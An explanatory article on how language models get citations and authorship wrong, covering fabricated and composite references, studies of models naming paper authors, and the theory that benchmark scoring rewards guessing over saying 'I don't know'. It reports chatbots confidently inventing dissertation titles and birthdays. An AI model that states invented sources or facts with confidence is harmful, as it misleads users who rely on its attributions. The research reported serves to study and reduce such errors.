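# How Language Models Get Sources and Authors Wrong

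## What an attribution is and the ways it goes wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When people ask who wrote a paper, who said a famous line, which court decided a case or which study supports a medical recommendation, the chatbots usually answer with a name. The name may belong to someone who was not involved, or to a paper that does not exist. Researchers tend to classify such errors as "hallucination", meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported.

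An attribution is a statement that a claim, quotation, work or discovery comes from a particular person or source. A claim can be true even if its attribution is wrong, and the reverse. For example, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but Marie Curie did not discover this. A historian can also correctly attribute to Ptolemy the false claim that the Sun circles the Earth.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test for this link. It applies to a sentence s that a reader can understand on its own, given the date. The sentence is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary hearer would agree, with some chosen degree of confidence, that "According to P, s". One of their examples is the sentence that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives only his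 birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968), but a hearer can easily work out his age from these, so the sentence passes. The test does not check whether Wikipedia's dates are correct.

A source can pass this test without deserving credit for the idea. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, analyzed a published passage on water use that cites a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues for the term "virtual water", meaning the water embodied in a product. J. A. Allan introduced and defined that term in the 1990s. Chen and colleagues may well define it correctly, in which case "According to Chen and colleagues" passes the test even though the passage credits the wrong people.

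### One finding, six failures

An invented example makes the failures easier to compare. Suppose that in 2014 Ilse Varga correctly reported in the *Journal of Hedgerow Ecology* that street lighting cut moth visits to clover by a third.

A **fabricated reference** is a reference to a work that does not exist. A model asked for a source on moths and street lighting might offer "Daniel Marsh, 'Artificial light and nocturnal pollination', *European Review of Field Biology*, 2016", even though no such author, article or journal exists. The claim that the moths avoid the clover is still true. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 bad references that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One of the references credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article in a real engineering journal and includes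 volume and page numbers.

A **composite reference** mixes real details with wrong ones. "Varga, 'Moths and the lit roadside', *Journal of Hedgerow Ecology*, 2017" has the right author and journal, but an invented title and the wrong year. One reference in Ansari's collection lists nine power-systems researchers who did publish together in 2020, but the title, volume and page range are not those of their paper.

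Studies disagree about how many false references are invented and how many are distorted versions of real ones. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 references as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references generated by several models, found much less invention. Of its unverified references, 6.0% had no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication, 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, and 58.3% were probably real papers that had narrowly missed the matching threshold. Much of the gap comes from the method. Ansari examined every field of references that human checkers had already judged to be probable hallucinations, whereas the audit took everything that failed an automatic match and sorted it by similarity score. A title built from a discipline's stock phrases will resemble some real title by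 chance, so a few of the "corrupted versions" are probably inventions.

A **misattribution** credits work to someone who did not do it, and it can occur without a false reference. "Petra Holm showed that street lighting cuts moth visits to clover" is a misattribution if Holm is a real ecologist who only reviewed Varga's work. The virtual water case is another example. A composite reference can also be a misattribution. Ansari describes one that cites a real paper on testing models' reasoning but omits two of its authors and adds a man who did not write it, misstating who did the work.

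A writer can also give every detail of Varga's paper correctly but cite it for the statement that street lighting reduces the clover seed harvest. She counted moths, not seeds. This is an **unsupported citation**, in which the writer cites a real source for a claim it does not support.

**Omitted attribution** leaves out the source without stating anything false, as in "Research shows that street lighting cuts moth visits to clover by a third," which doesn't name Varga. The omission is a failure only where a reader could expect a name. A writer doesn't need to cite Newton for gravity, for example. Ansorge found that the same passage on water never credits A. Hoekstra for the concept of the water footprint, and complains that authors treat other people's ideas as common knowledge too early.

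The remaining failure is **acceptance of a false source**, in which the user makes a false attribution and the model accepts it. For example, a user asks, "Since Petra Holm proved in 2014 that street lighting keeps moths off clover, which lamps would she recommend?", and the model discusses Holm's discovery and which lamps she would probably recommend. The answer may look exactly like an ordinary misattribution, and a reader can tell only from the question that the error came from the user.

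### How a model comes to write a reference

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the program picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reference is therefore a product,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and no factor in it compares the finished string with a library catalogue. As Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe the process, the model combines surnames, title words and venues that often occur together in a field, and the rigid format of references makes the imitation easy. An early slip also shapes what follows. If the surname comes out as "Holm", the model predicts the title and journal from text that already contains "Holm", and the result can be perfectly coherent and wrong. The same procedure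 produces correct references when training has made the right continuation much more probable than its rivals, so it explains how invention is possible and says little about how often it happens.

Language models lose the link between a fact and its source during training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token in each training document more probable. This objective doesn't require a label recording which document each fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, added such labels by training a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on documents full of facts about fictitious people, each with its own identifier. When the identifier appeared once, at the end of the document, the model learned the facts well but did poorly at naming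 the document they came from. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those correct answers.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw the same split with real scientific papers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model trained on text with titles appended scored 65.7 for answers and 2.4 for citation precision. Extra training on examples that linked sources to facts and facts to sources raised citation precision to 32.6, while the answer score barely changed, at 66.6. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 93.0 for answers and 0.0 for citations. That zero is somewhat harsh because a citation counted only if it matched the one expected title, and GPT-4.1 had to produce titles freely, while the researchers restricted the smaller models to a list of known titles.

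Models learn many attributions because phrases like "Varga (2014) found" appear in other people's papers, and a model can learn them like any other string of words. It can learn false references the same way. Ansari traced one phantom reference in a NeurIPS paper to the first version of an earlier preprint, which contained the same one, and suspects that a model had absorbed it from there. This is hard to prove because finding where in its training data a model learned something is still an open research question, as *NanoKnow* (2026) notes.

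So far the model has worked from memory alone, which researchers call closed-book answering. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) contrasts it with an open-book exam, in which a student may look things up. Retrieval is the open-book version. A search component fetches documents and places them in the model's input, so the model can copy "Varga" and "2014" instead of reconstructing them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) reports that a closed-book model scored 34.5 on a standard set of factual questions and an earlier retrieval system scored 41.5. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real search results still invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

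*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, separates systems that search before writing from systems that write first and then look for documents that fit. A document found afterwards may support the answer, but the answer did not come from it.

A simple way to look for an answer's source is to ask the model. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four OLMo and Qwen models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Deleting or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. The reply changed in every eligible case when the researchers replaced the internal state the model had stored while processing the question and answer with the state from a run with a different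 kind of document. The models evidently keep a trace that distinguishes "document" from "memory" within one conversation. The experiment does not establish how accurate such replies are in general, and the trace does not identify a training document.

### Errors per reference, per paper and per answer

Suppose a model gets 1% of references wrong, each independently of the others. A paper with 40 references then has a chance of

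$$1-(1-0.01)^{40}\approx 0.33$$

of containing at least one error. "One reference in a hundred" and "one paper in three" describe the same situation.

The figure per paper depends on the strong assumption that errors are independent. A hundred such papers contain 4,000 references, 40 of them wrong. If the 40 errors are scattered at random, they fall in about 33 papers, but if one careless author made them all, they fall in only one. Published papers show the same gap between the error rates per reference and per paper, though both rates are far lower. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references among 2.2 million, roughly one in 3,000, in 604 of 56,381 papers, or 1.07%.

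Error rates per reply also depend on how many references each reply contains, which varies and can be zero. If a chatbot gives five references per reply and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 67% of its replies contain an error. If it instead declines half of 100 questions and gives one reference for each of the rest, ten of them wrong, then 20% of its references are wrong but only 10% of its replies contain an error. A model can therefore lower its error rate per reply by declining more often, even if its references are no more accurate.

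The same arithmetic applies within a single reference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the bibliographic entries of 931 papers. The models got 83.6% of fields (such as author, title, year and pages) right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Each entry had about eight scored fields, so if errors were independent, only about 24% of entries would have been entirely correct. The errors cluster, partly because a model that picks the wrong paper gets several fields wrong at once.

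### What a database lookup can catch

Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, divide reference checking into three layers: whether the work exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the claim. Software can do most of the first two checks by querying bibliographic databases. This should expose Daniel Marsh's imaginary article and, if the software compares every field, Varga's imaginary 2017 paper.

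Studies differ on which fields of a reference must match the record. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, because they are looking for works that nobody can trace, so a real title with entirely wrong authors passes. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, count a reference as fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year is wrong, with some leeway for name formats and for preprints that later became journal articles. This stricter rule can catch real errors that a title check misses. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, set aside 225 suspicious references, typically ones whose title matched a real publication but whose author information did not. A working link is also weak evidence that a reference is correct. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (November 2025), GPT-4o supplied 33 DOIs (permanent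 article identifiers) for references it had made up, and 21 of them led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

Lookups can also flag real references as fake. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references and matched 95.1% on the first pass. Many of the failures were non-academic sources or titles that the software had misread, so they subtracted the pre-chatbot rate of unmatched references and treated only the excess as hallucinated. Their final check accepts a title that several papers cite consistently. This is sensible for obscure books, but it would also accept a nonexistent work if enough authors had copied the reference from one another.

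The unsupported citation passes all of these checks because Varga's paper exists and its details are correct. Someone has to read the paper and notice that it contains nothing about seeds. Omitted attribution leaves nothing to look up in a database. If a model accepts a false source from a user, a lookup can detect the error only if the source does not exist or its details are wrong. Misattribution of a discovery can be even harder to detect. A reader who opened the 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues might find virtual water properly defined there and see nothing wrong. Ansorge recognised the error because water footprints are his field and he already knew Allan's work.

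## Naming the authors of a paper from its title

A published paper's authorship is about the easiest attribution to check, because the paper lists its authors. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), all answering closed-book. Any wrong name is a misattribution, since the paper exists and the question gives its correct title.

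Zhong and colleagues expected more errors on papers that rarely appear in the training text. AI companies keep most of that text secret, so outsiders can't count how often a paper appears. The researchers used citation counts instead, since each citation puts the title and some of the authors' names into one more document.

### Choosing the papers

Most papers are obscure. Zhong and colleagues drew ten million records at random from the Open Academic Graph, a bibliographic database. They kept English-language journal and conference papers that had at most 20 authors and whose details matched those in a second database, Semantic Scholar. That left 1.92 million papers, which had a median of seven citations, and only about 1.5% had more than 256.

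A plain random sample would therefore contain almost no famous papers. The researchers sorted the collection into eight fields and 13 citation bands (0–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on, doubling up to more than 4,096), and drew up to 100 papers for each combination of field and band. Some combinations in the top bands had fewer than 100 papers, so the total is 9,108 rather than 10,400.

The researchers also checked whether citations track prevalence, using a separate sample of 6,048 papers. They first searched Google for each exact title together with its authors' names. The raw counts were unreliable. An uncited paper by H. White called "Is this tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million hits, presumably because the phrase is so common. After the researchers discarded the highest fifth of counts in each citation band, the average rose from about 3 hits for the least cited papers to 282 for the most cited,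 with nearly all of the increase above 128 citations.

Then they searched two open collections of training text for passages containing both the title and the first author. In the collection used to train OLMo 2, a model whose makers document their data, the average rose from 0.02 matches per paper in the lowest band to 661 in the highest. But a few papers account for most of these matches, and the median paper had none in every band except the top one. The results also depend on the exact form of the title. Capitalising every word cut the top band's average from 661 to 18, so a count of zero may only mean that the title appears in a slightly different form. Citation counts clearly separate famous papers from the rest, but it is much less certain whether a typical paper with 50 citations appears more often in training text than one with 5.

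### Errors fall as citations rise

To score an answer, Zhong and colleagues compare two lists of names. Let M be the number of names on both lists, H the number of wrong names the model supplied, and U the number of true authors it left out. The error rate is

$$\text{error}=\frac{H+U}{M+H+U},$$

which is one minus the Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of overlap between sets. Suppose a paper has three authors and the model names one of them along with two people who had nothing to do with it. Then M = 1, H = 2 and U = 2, and the error is 4/5 = 0.8. The measure is a little harsher than intuition suggests. If a paper has two authors and the model gets one right and one wrong, the error is 0.67, not 0.5. A name counts as correct if the surname and first initial match.

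For papers with at most two citations, the error was above 0.98 for all three models. It fell steadily as citations increased, reaching 0.364 for GPT-4o, 0.362 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the most cited band, where Claude's advantage was largest. In a regression that also accounted for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations was associated with 34–36% lower odds of error.

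GPT-4o's average error also differed by field: it was 0.971 in materials science and 0.850 in physics. Zhong and colleagues suggest that paywalls and hard-to-read PDFs keep materials science out of training text, but they did not test this.

These averages understate the models' error rate across all papers, because about 30% of the sampled papers have more than 256 citations. Averaged over the three models, the share of wrong names in an answer ranges from 98% in the lowest citation band to 24% in the highest. Weighting each band by its share of the 1.92 million papers gives about 95%. People presumably ask about well-known papers more often than that weighting assumes, so a typical user would see fewer errors.

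The models also pad short author lists. When a paper had a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them wrong. The prompt did not force this, since two of its six worked examples had only one author. The models seem to have learned how large a team each field usually has. For single-author papers, they gave 3.1 names in medicine, where teams are large, and 2.1 in mathematics. Padding adds error even when the model includes the right author, because one right name and one extra name make an error of 0.5. For papers with eleven or more authors, the models gave 10 names, 7 of them wrong.

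Models are most likely to get the first author right. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5%. Last authors, who lead the laboratory in many sciences, had no advantage. This fits the prevalence account, since other people's papers often name only the first author "and colleagues".

### Recall and recognition

A person who can't recall a name may still recognise it. To see whether the same holds for a model, Zhong and colleagues turned each of the 9,108 questions into a multiple-choice question for GPT-4o. It saw the title and year with four complete author lists: the true one and three of the same length, made up of names drawn at random from the same field. Guessing gives 25% correct, so they rescaled the raw accuracy *a* to

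$$\frac{a-0.25}{0.75},$$

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

On papers with 0–2 citations, GPT-4o picked the right author list 84% of the time, or 79% after correcting for chance. When it had to write the names itself, it recovered about 1% of them. Across all citation bands, its written answers had an error above 0.5 on 8,342 papers, and it picked the right list for 93.9% of those, before correcting for chance.

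The researchers then repeated the test with harder wrong answers. In one version, they made each wrong list by replacing one author in the true list with somebody from the same field. In the other, they kept the first author and replaced one of the coauthors with a real collaborator of the first author. The table shows GPT-4o's results for five of the 13 bands. "Recall" is one minus the error rate of the written answers, and the last three columns are corrected for chance.

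| Citations | Recall | Random lists | Same-field swap | Collaborator swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.009 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.528 |
| 17–32 | 0.033 | 0.925 | 0.898 | 0.655 |
| 129–256 | 0.075 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.787 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.271 | 0.982 | 0.940 | 0.868 |
| 4,097 or more | 0.645 | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.945 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it. But GPT-4o could pick the right list without having stored it. It may have learned which surnames tend to appear in papers on liver cancer and choose the list that contains most of them. It may not even need the title. Real co-authors often share a country or a laboratory, while names drawn at random from all of chemistry usually don't, so the true list may be the only one that looks like a plausible team.

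The collaborator swap deals with much of this, because the substitute fits both the topic and the team. GPT-4o's score on the least cited papers fell by a third, from 0.789 to 0.528, but was still far above chance. The drop suggests that random lists had made the task too easy.

Swapping single names introduces a clue of its own. Say the authors are Abel, Brandt and Cole, and the wrong lists are "Abel, Brandt, Dunn", "Abel, Ekman, Cole" and "Abel, Brandt, Fuchs". Only the true list consists entirely of names that also appear in other lists, so someone who has never seen the title can pick it out. Exam writers call this convergence. NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns that examinees can guess the option whose terms are repeated most often.

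The clue disappears only when all three wrong lists replace the same author. For a two-author paper, this always happens in the collaborator version, because the first author never changes. In the same-field version, it happens a quarter of the time if each list picks its position independently. The collaborator version is therefore harder both because its names are better matched and because the clue is available less often, so the drop from 0.782 to 0.528 can't be attributed entirely to better-matched names.

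Language models use clues of this kind. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four open models the answer options from three standard tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did better than they would have by always choosing the most frequent answer letter, and in several cases they seemed to compare the options with one another. The effect persists in newer models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a test of grade-school science from the options alone. The models' written reasoning often reconstructed the missing question, so such success does not always come from a superficial shortcut.

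Zhong and colleagues don't report showing GPT-4o the four author lists without the title, which is the obvious control. If its corrected score dropped to about zero, the 0.528 would be good evidence that it knows something about these particular papers. If it still scored 0.5, the author lists alone would explain almost all of the original score.

For papers with 0–2 citations, the search of OLMo's training text found the title together with the first author 0.02 times on average. Exact searches miss a lot, and GPT-4o learned from different text, but it is still hard to believe that GPT-4o memorised the author lists of most papers that almost nobody cites. It seems more likely to have relied on a sense of which names fit the title. For papers with hundreds or thousands of citations, it is much more plausible that GPT-4o stored the names but failed to recall them.

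Other research suggests that models store facts they can't always recall when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model completed it correctly in more than half of its attempts, or answered a direct question placed after the same passage. This test is stricter than multiple choice because the model isn't shown the answer. They then asked for the same facts in ordinary questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third.

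Rarity reduced recall more than it reduced storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but 63.3% of those from the least visited. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed. But a little-visited Wikipedia page is far better known than an uncited paper, so these results don't carry over to Zhong and colleagues' lowest bands.

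Word order may also matter. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall a fact less well when the question reverses the order in which the source text mentions its two parts. GPT-5 scored 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse, though reversal did no harm on multiple-choice questions. Reference lists usually put authors before titles, so asking who wrote a paper with a given title reverses that order. On a paper's first page, the title comes first. Zhong and colleagues asked in only one direction, so we can't tell from their data how much order contributes.

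*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that extra training on example answers cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. After the training, the model could still pick out many answers it had previously been able to produce, so there is little doubt that it still stored them.

### Signals before the first name

Zhong and colleagues also looked for signs of a paper's prevalence in models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. GPT-4o and Claude don't expose their activations, so the researchers switched to two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes a name, and trained a probe to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from them.

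On papers it wasn't trained on, the probe explained 61.5% of the variation for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral. A predictor using field, year, number of authors and title length explained 3.9%, and one using the words and meaning of the title explained 13%. The probe failed when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among the papers. These results agree with earlier findings, noted in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), that activations reflect how often terms occur in training text.

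Zhong and colleagues interpret the signal as familiarity with the particular paper, but it could also be good judgement about titles. A 32-billion-parameter model can probably tell from a title that a paper sounds like a major review or a widely used method, and do so better than the simple text predictor they compared it with. Testing the model on titles of papers published after its training ended would separate the two explanations, because it can't be familiar with those papers.

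The models also made fewer errors on papers with a higher predicted citation count. Qwen's average error was 0.994 in the lowest tenth of predictions and 0.843 in the highest. The researchers estimate that the internal signal accounts for 67.3% of the link between citations and errors in Qwen and 51.9% in Mistral. These percentages may overstate the signal's role, because a probe trained to reproduce citation counts will share much of their correlation with errors whether or not the model uses the signal.

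A steering test gets closer to cause and effect. The researchers subtracted the average activations for papers the model got wrong from the average for papers it got right. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space. They then pushed the activations the opposite way while the model answered questions about 50 papers it normally attributed correctly. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. (The paper does not explain why the starting rates are above zero for papers chosen as successes.)

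Any push of that size makes the models less accurate. Pushing in five random directions raised the error to 30–48% in Qwen and 48–52% in Mistral. The direction the probe had learned from citation counts is the fairer comparison, because it was defined without using correct answers. Pushing in that direction raised the error to 58% in Qwen and 64% in Mistral, higher than any random direction but not by a wide margin for 50 papers. Pushing the other way did not help the models name authors they had missed, so Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the signal causes the errors.

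### When the model has to answer

The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to decline. A model that had never encountered a paper could only guess, so the error rates may be a poor measure of how often a chatbot would give false authors when it isn't required to name any. Zhong and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. First, the share of wrong names among those given, counted separately from omissions, follows the same trend with citations. Second, the multiple-choice results show that lack of knowledge alone does not explain the failures.

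Neither reply fully answers the objection. Forced guessing would produce the same trend in wrong names, because models have to guess more often about obscure papers, and the multiple-choice results are weakest for those papers. The researchers also tried two other prompts on 1,004 papers, one stressing care and the other adopting an expert's voice. DeepSeek-R1's results hardly changed, but neither prompt allowed it to answer "unknown". The finding about recall still holds, since a model that declined to answer would also have failed to name the authors. But the study can't be used to estimate how often models give false names in ordinary use, because that depends on how readily they abstain.

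In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, with full bibliographic details, and told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. He checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

Accuracy again rose with citations. Among references to real papers, the similarity between the generated and true records correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. In the 68 partly correct references, GPT-4.1 began to get first authors right at much lower citation counts than co-authors, whose names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. This matches what Zhong and colleagues found for author position with a different model and task.

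Niimi also proposes a saturation point at about 1,200 citations, beyond which the model reproduces references almost word for word. That cutoff looks too sharp, because it comes from the least cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references, and his own examples include failures well above it. For example, GPT-4.1 credited "Switch Transformers", a paper with 3,143 citations, to Shazeer, He, Strope, Roy and Wu. Its authors are Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer.

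When Zhong and colleagues supplied the titles, GPT-4o did much worse than such a threshold would suggest, with a recall of only 0.271 for papers with 1,025–2,048 citations. The two studies used different models and fields, and they also selected papers differently. A model that picks its own papers tends to pick famous ones (the median in Niimi's set was 818 citations, against 7 in Zhong and colleagues' collection), and it can already produce their titles. A user may ask about an obscure paper whose title the model could not have produced.

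Sometimes the user has only a finding and wants to know where it came from. *EconCausal*, a 2025 benchmark of economic reasoning, includes a small test of this, in which 19 models without search had to identify 68 economics and finance papers from descriptions of the setting, cause and outcome each one studied. Closed commercial models gave the right title, journal and at least one correct author 22.7% of the time, while open models did so 0.6% of the time. Within a given model, naming a paper correctly was not consistently linked to correctly predicting the direction of the effect reported in the paper.

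## Why a model names someone instead of saying it does not know

Zhong and colleagues' prompt required a list of names, but chatbots also give false answers when they are free to decline. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is the paper's first author. None of the chatbots searched the web. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek-R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001.

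Each answer is a composite reference, with a title Kalai could easily have written. Inviting a model to decline does not always help. Kalai was born in autumn, but when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday "if you know", it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is enough by itself to produce errors about rare facts. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant and could teach it to say it does not know, but the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

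### Facts that follow no pattern

The argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a statement is true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, we count a statement as "judged true" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

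$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_judge is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it judges true and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

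The judge can fail in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a truth, the model has given that truth too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability goes to other statements below the threshold, most of which are false because falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

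A judge can learn to spot spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For such arbitrary facts the researchers derive a bound that depends on how often each fact appears. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that the N training examples contain no errors. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

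$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though a model can memorise them, because they indicate how many facts the data leaves out. This idea comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

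Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then the singleton rate, sr, is 0.2. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the second term is about 0.005. The third term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound falls to about 8%. With 10,000 statements, the third term is 0.9, which makes the bound negative and so useless.

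The 18% error rate applies when questions cover people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher rate, for the same reason that Zhong and colleagues' models did worst on rarely cited papers.

Authorship only partly fits these assumptions. Names follow patterns, so a model can guess them better than chance, as GPT-4o probably did in the multiple-choice test, and the bound might be too high for authors. But training text also contains false references and the same reference in many formats, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to increase errors. The theorem is a good reason to expect errors about rare facts, but it isn't enough to calculate an error rate for authors.

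The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error. The bound still holds because the program is badly calibrated, which makes δ large. Post-training can make a base model behave somewhat more like this program.

### What a guess is worth

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but may score it lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A developer who wants to top the leaderboards thus has little reason to train a model to decline when it is unsure.

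Zhong and colleagues' measure also favors guessing. A model that names nobody gets an error of 1, the same as a model that names five wrong people, but a single correct guess lowers the error.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

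$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula yields 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
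| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 40% sure who wrote a paper should name that person in an ordinary test and decline under any of the three penalties. At 80%, the right choice depends on the threshold, so Kalai and colleagues want the question to state it. If the penalty is not stated, only a model that is always right can be best under every penalty. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect while dozens of leaderboards reward guessing.

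Exam boards have long used such penalties, and the arithmetic is hard to dispute. How much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading is much less certain, because developers train models to decline despite the leaderboards. The rule also works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

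### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Incentives explain why a developer might end up with a model that guesses, but not what happens inside the model when it does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They approximated the model's computations with a large set of components called "features", each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a famous name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a particular prompt, and tested their findings by changing features in the model itself.

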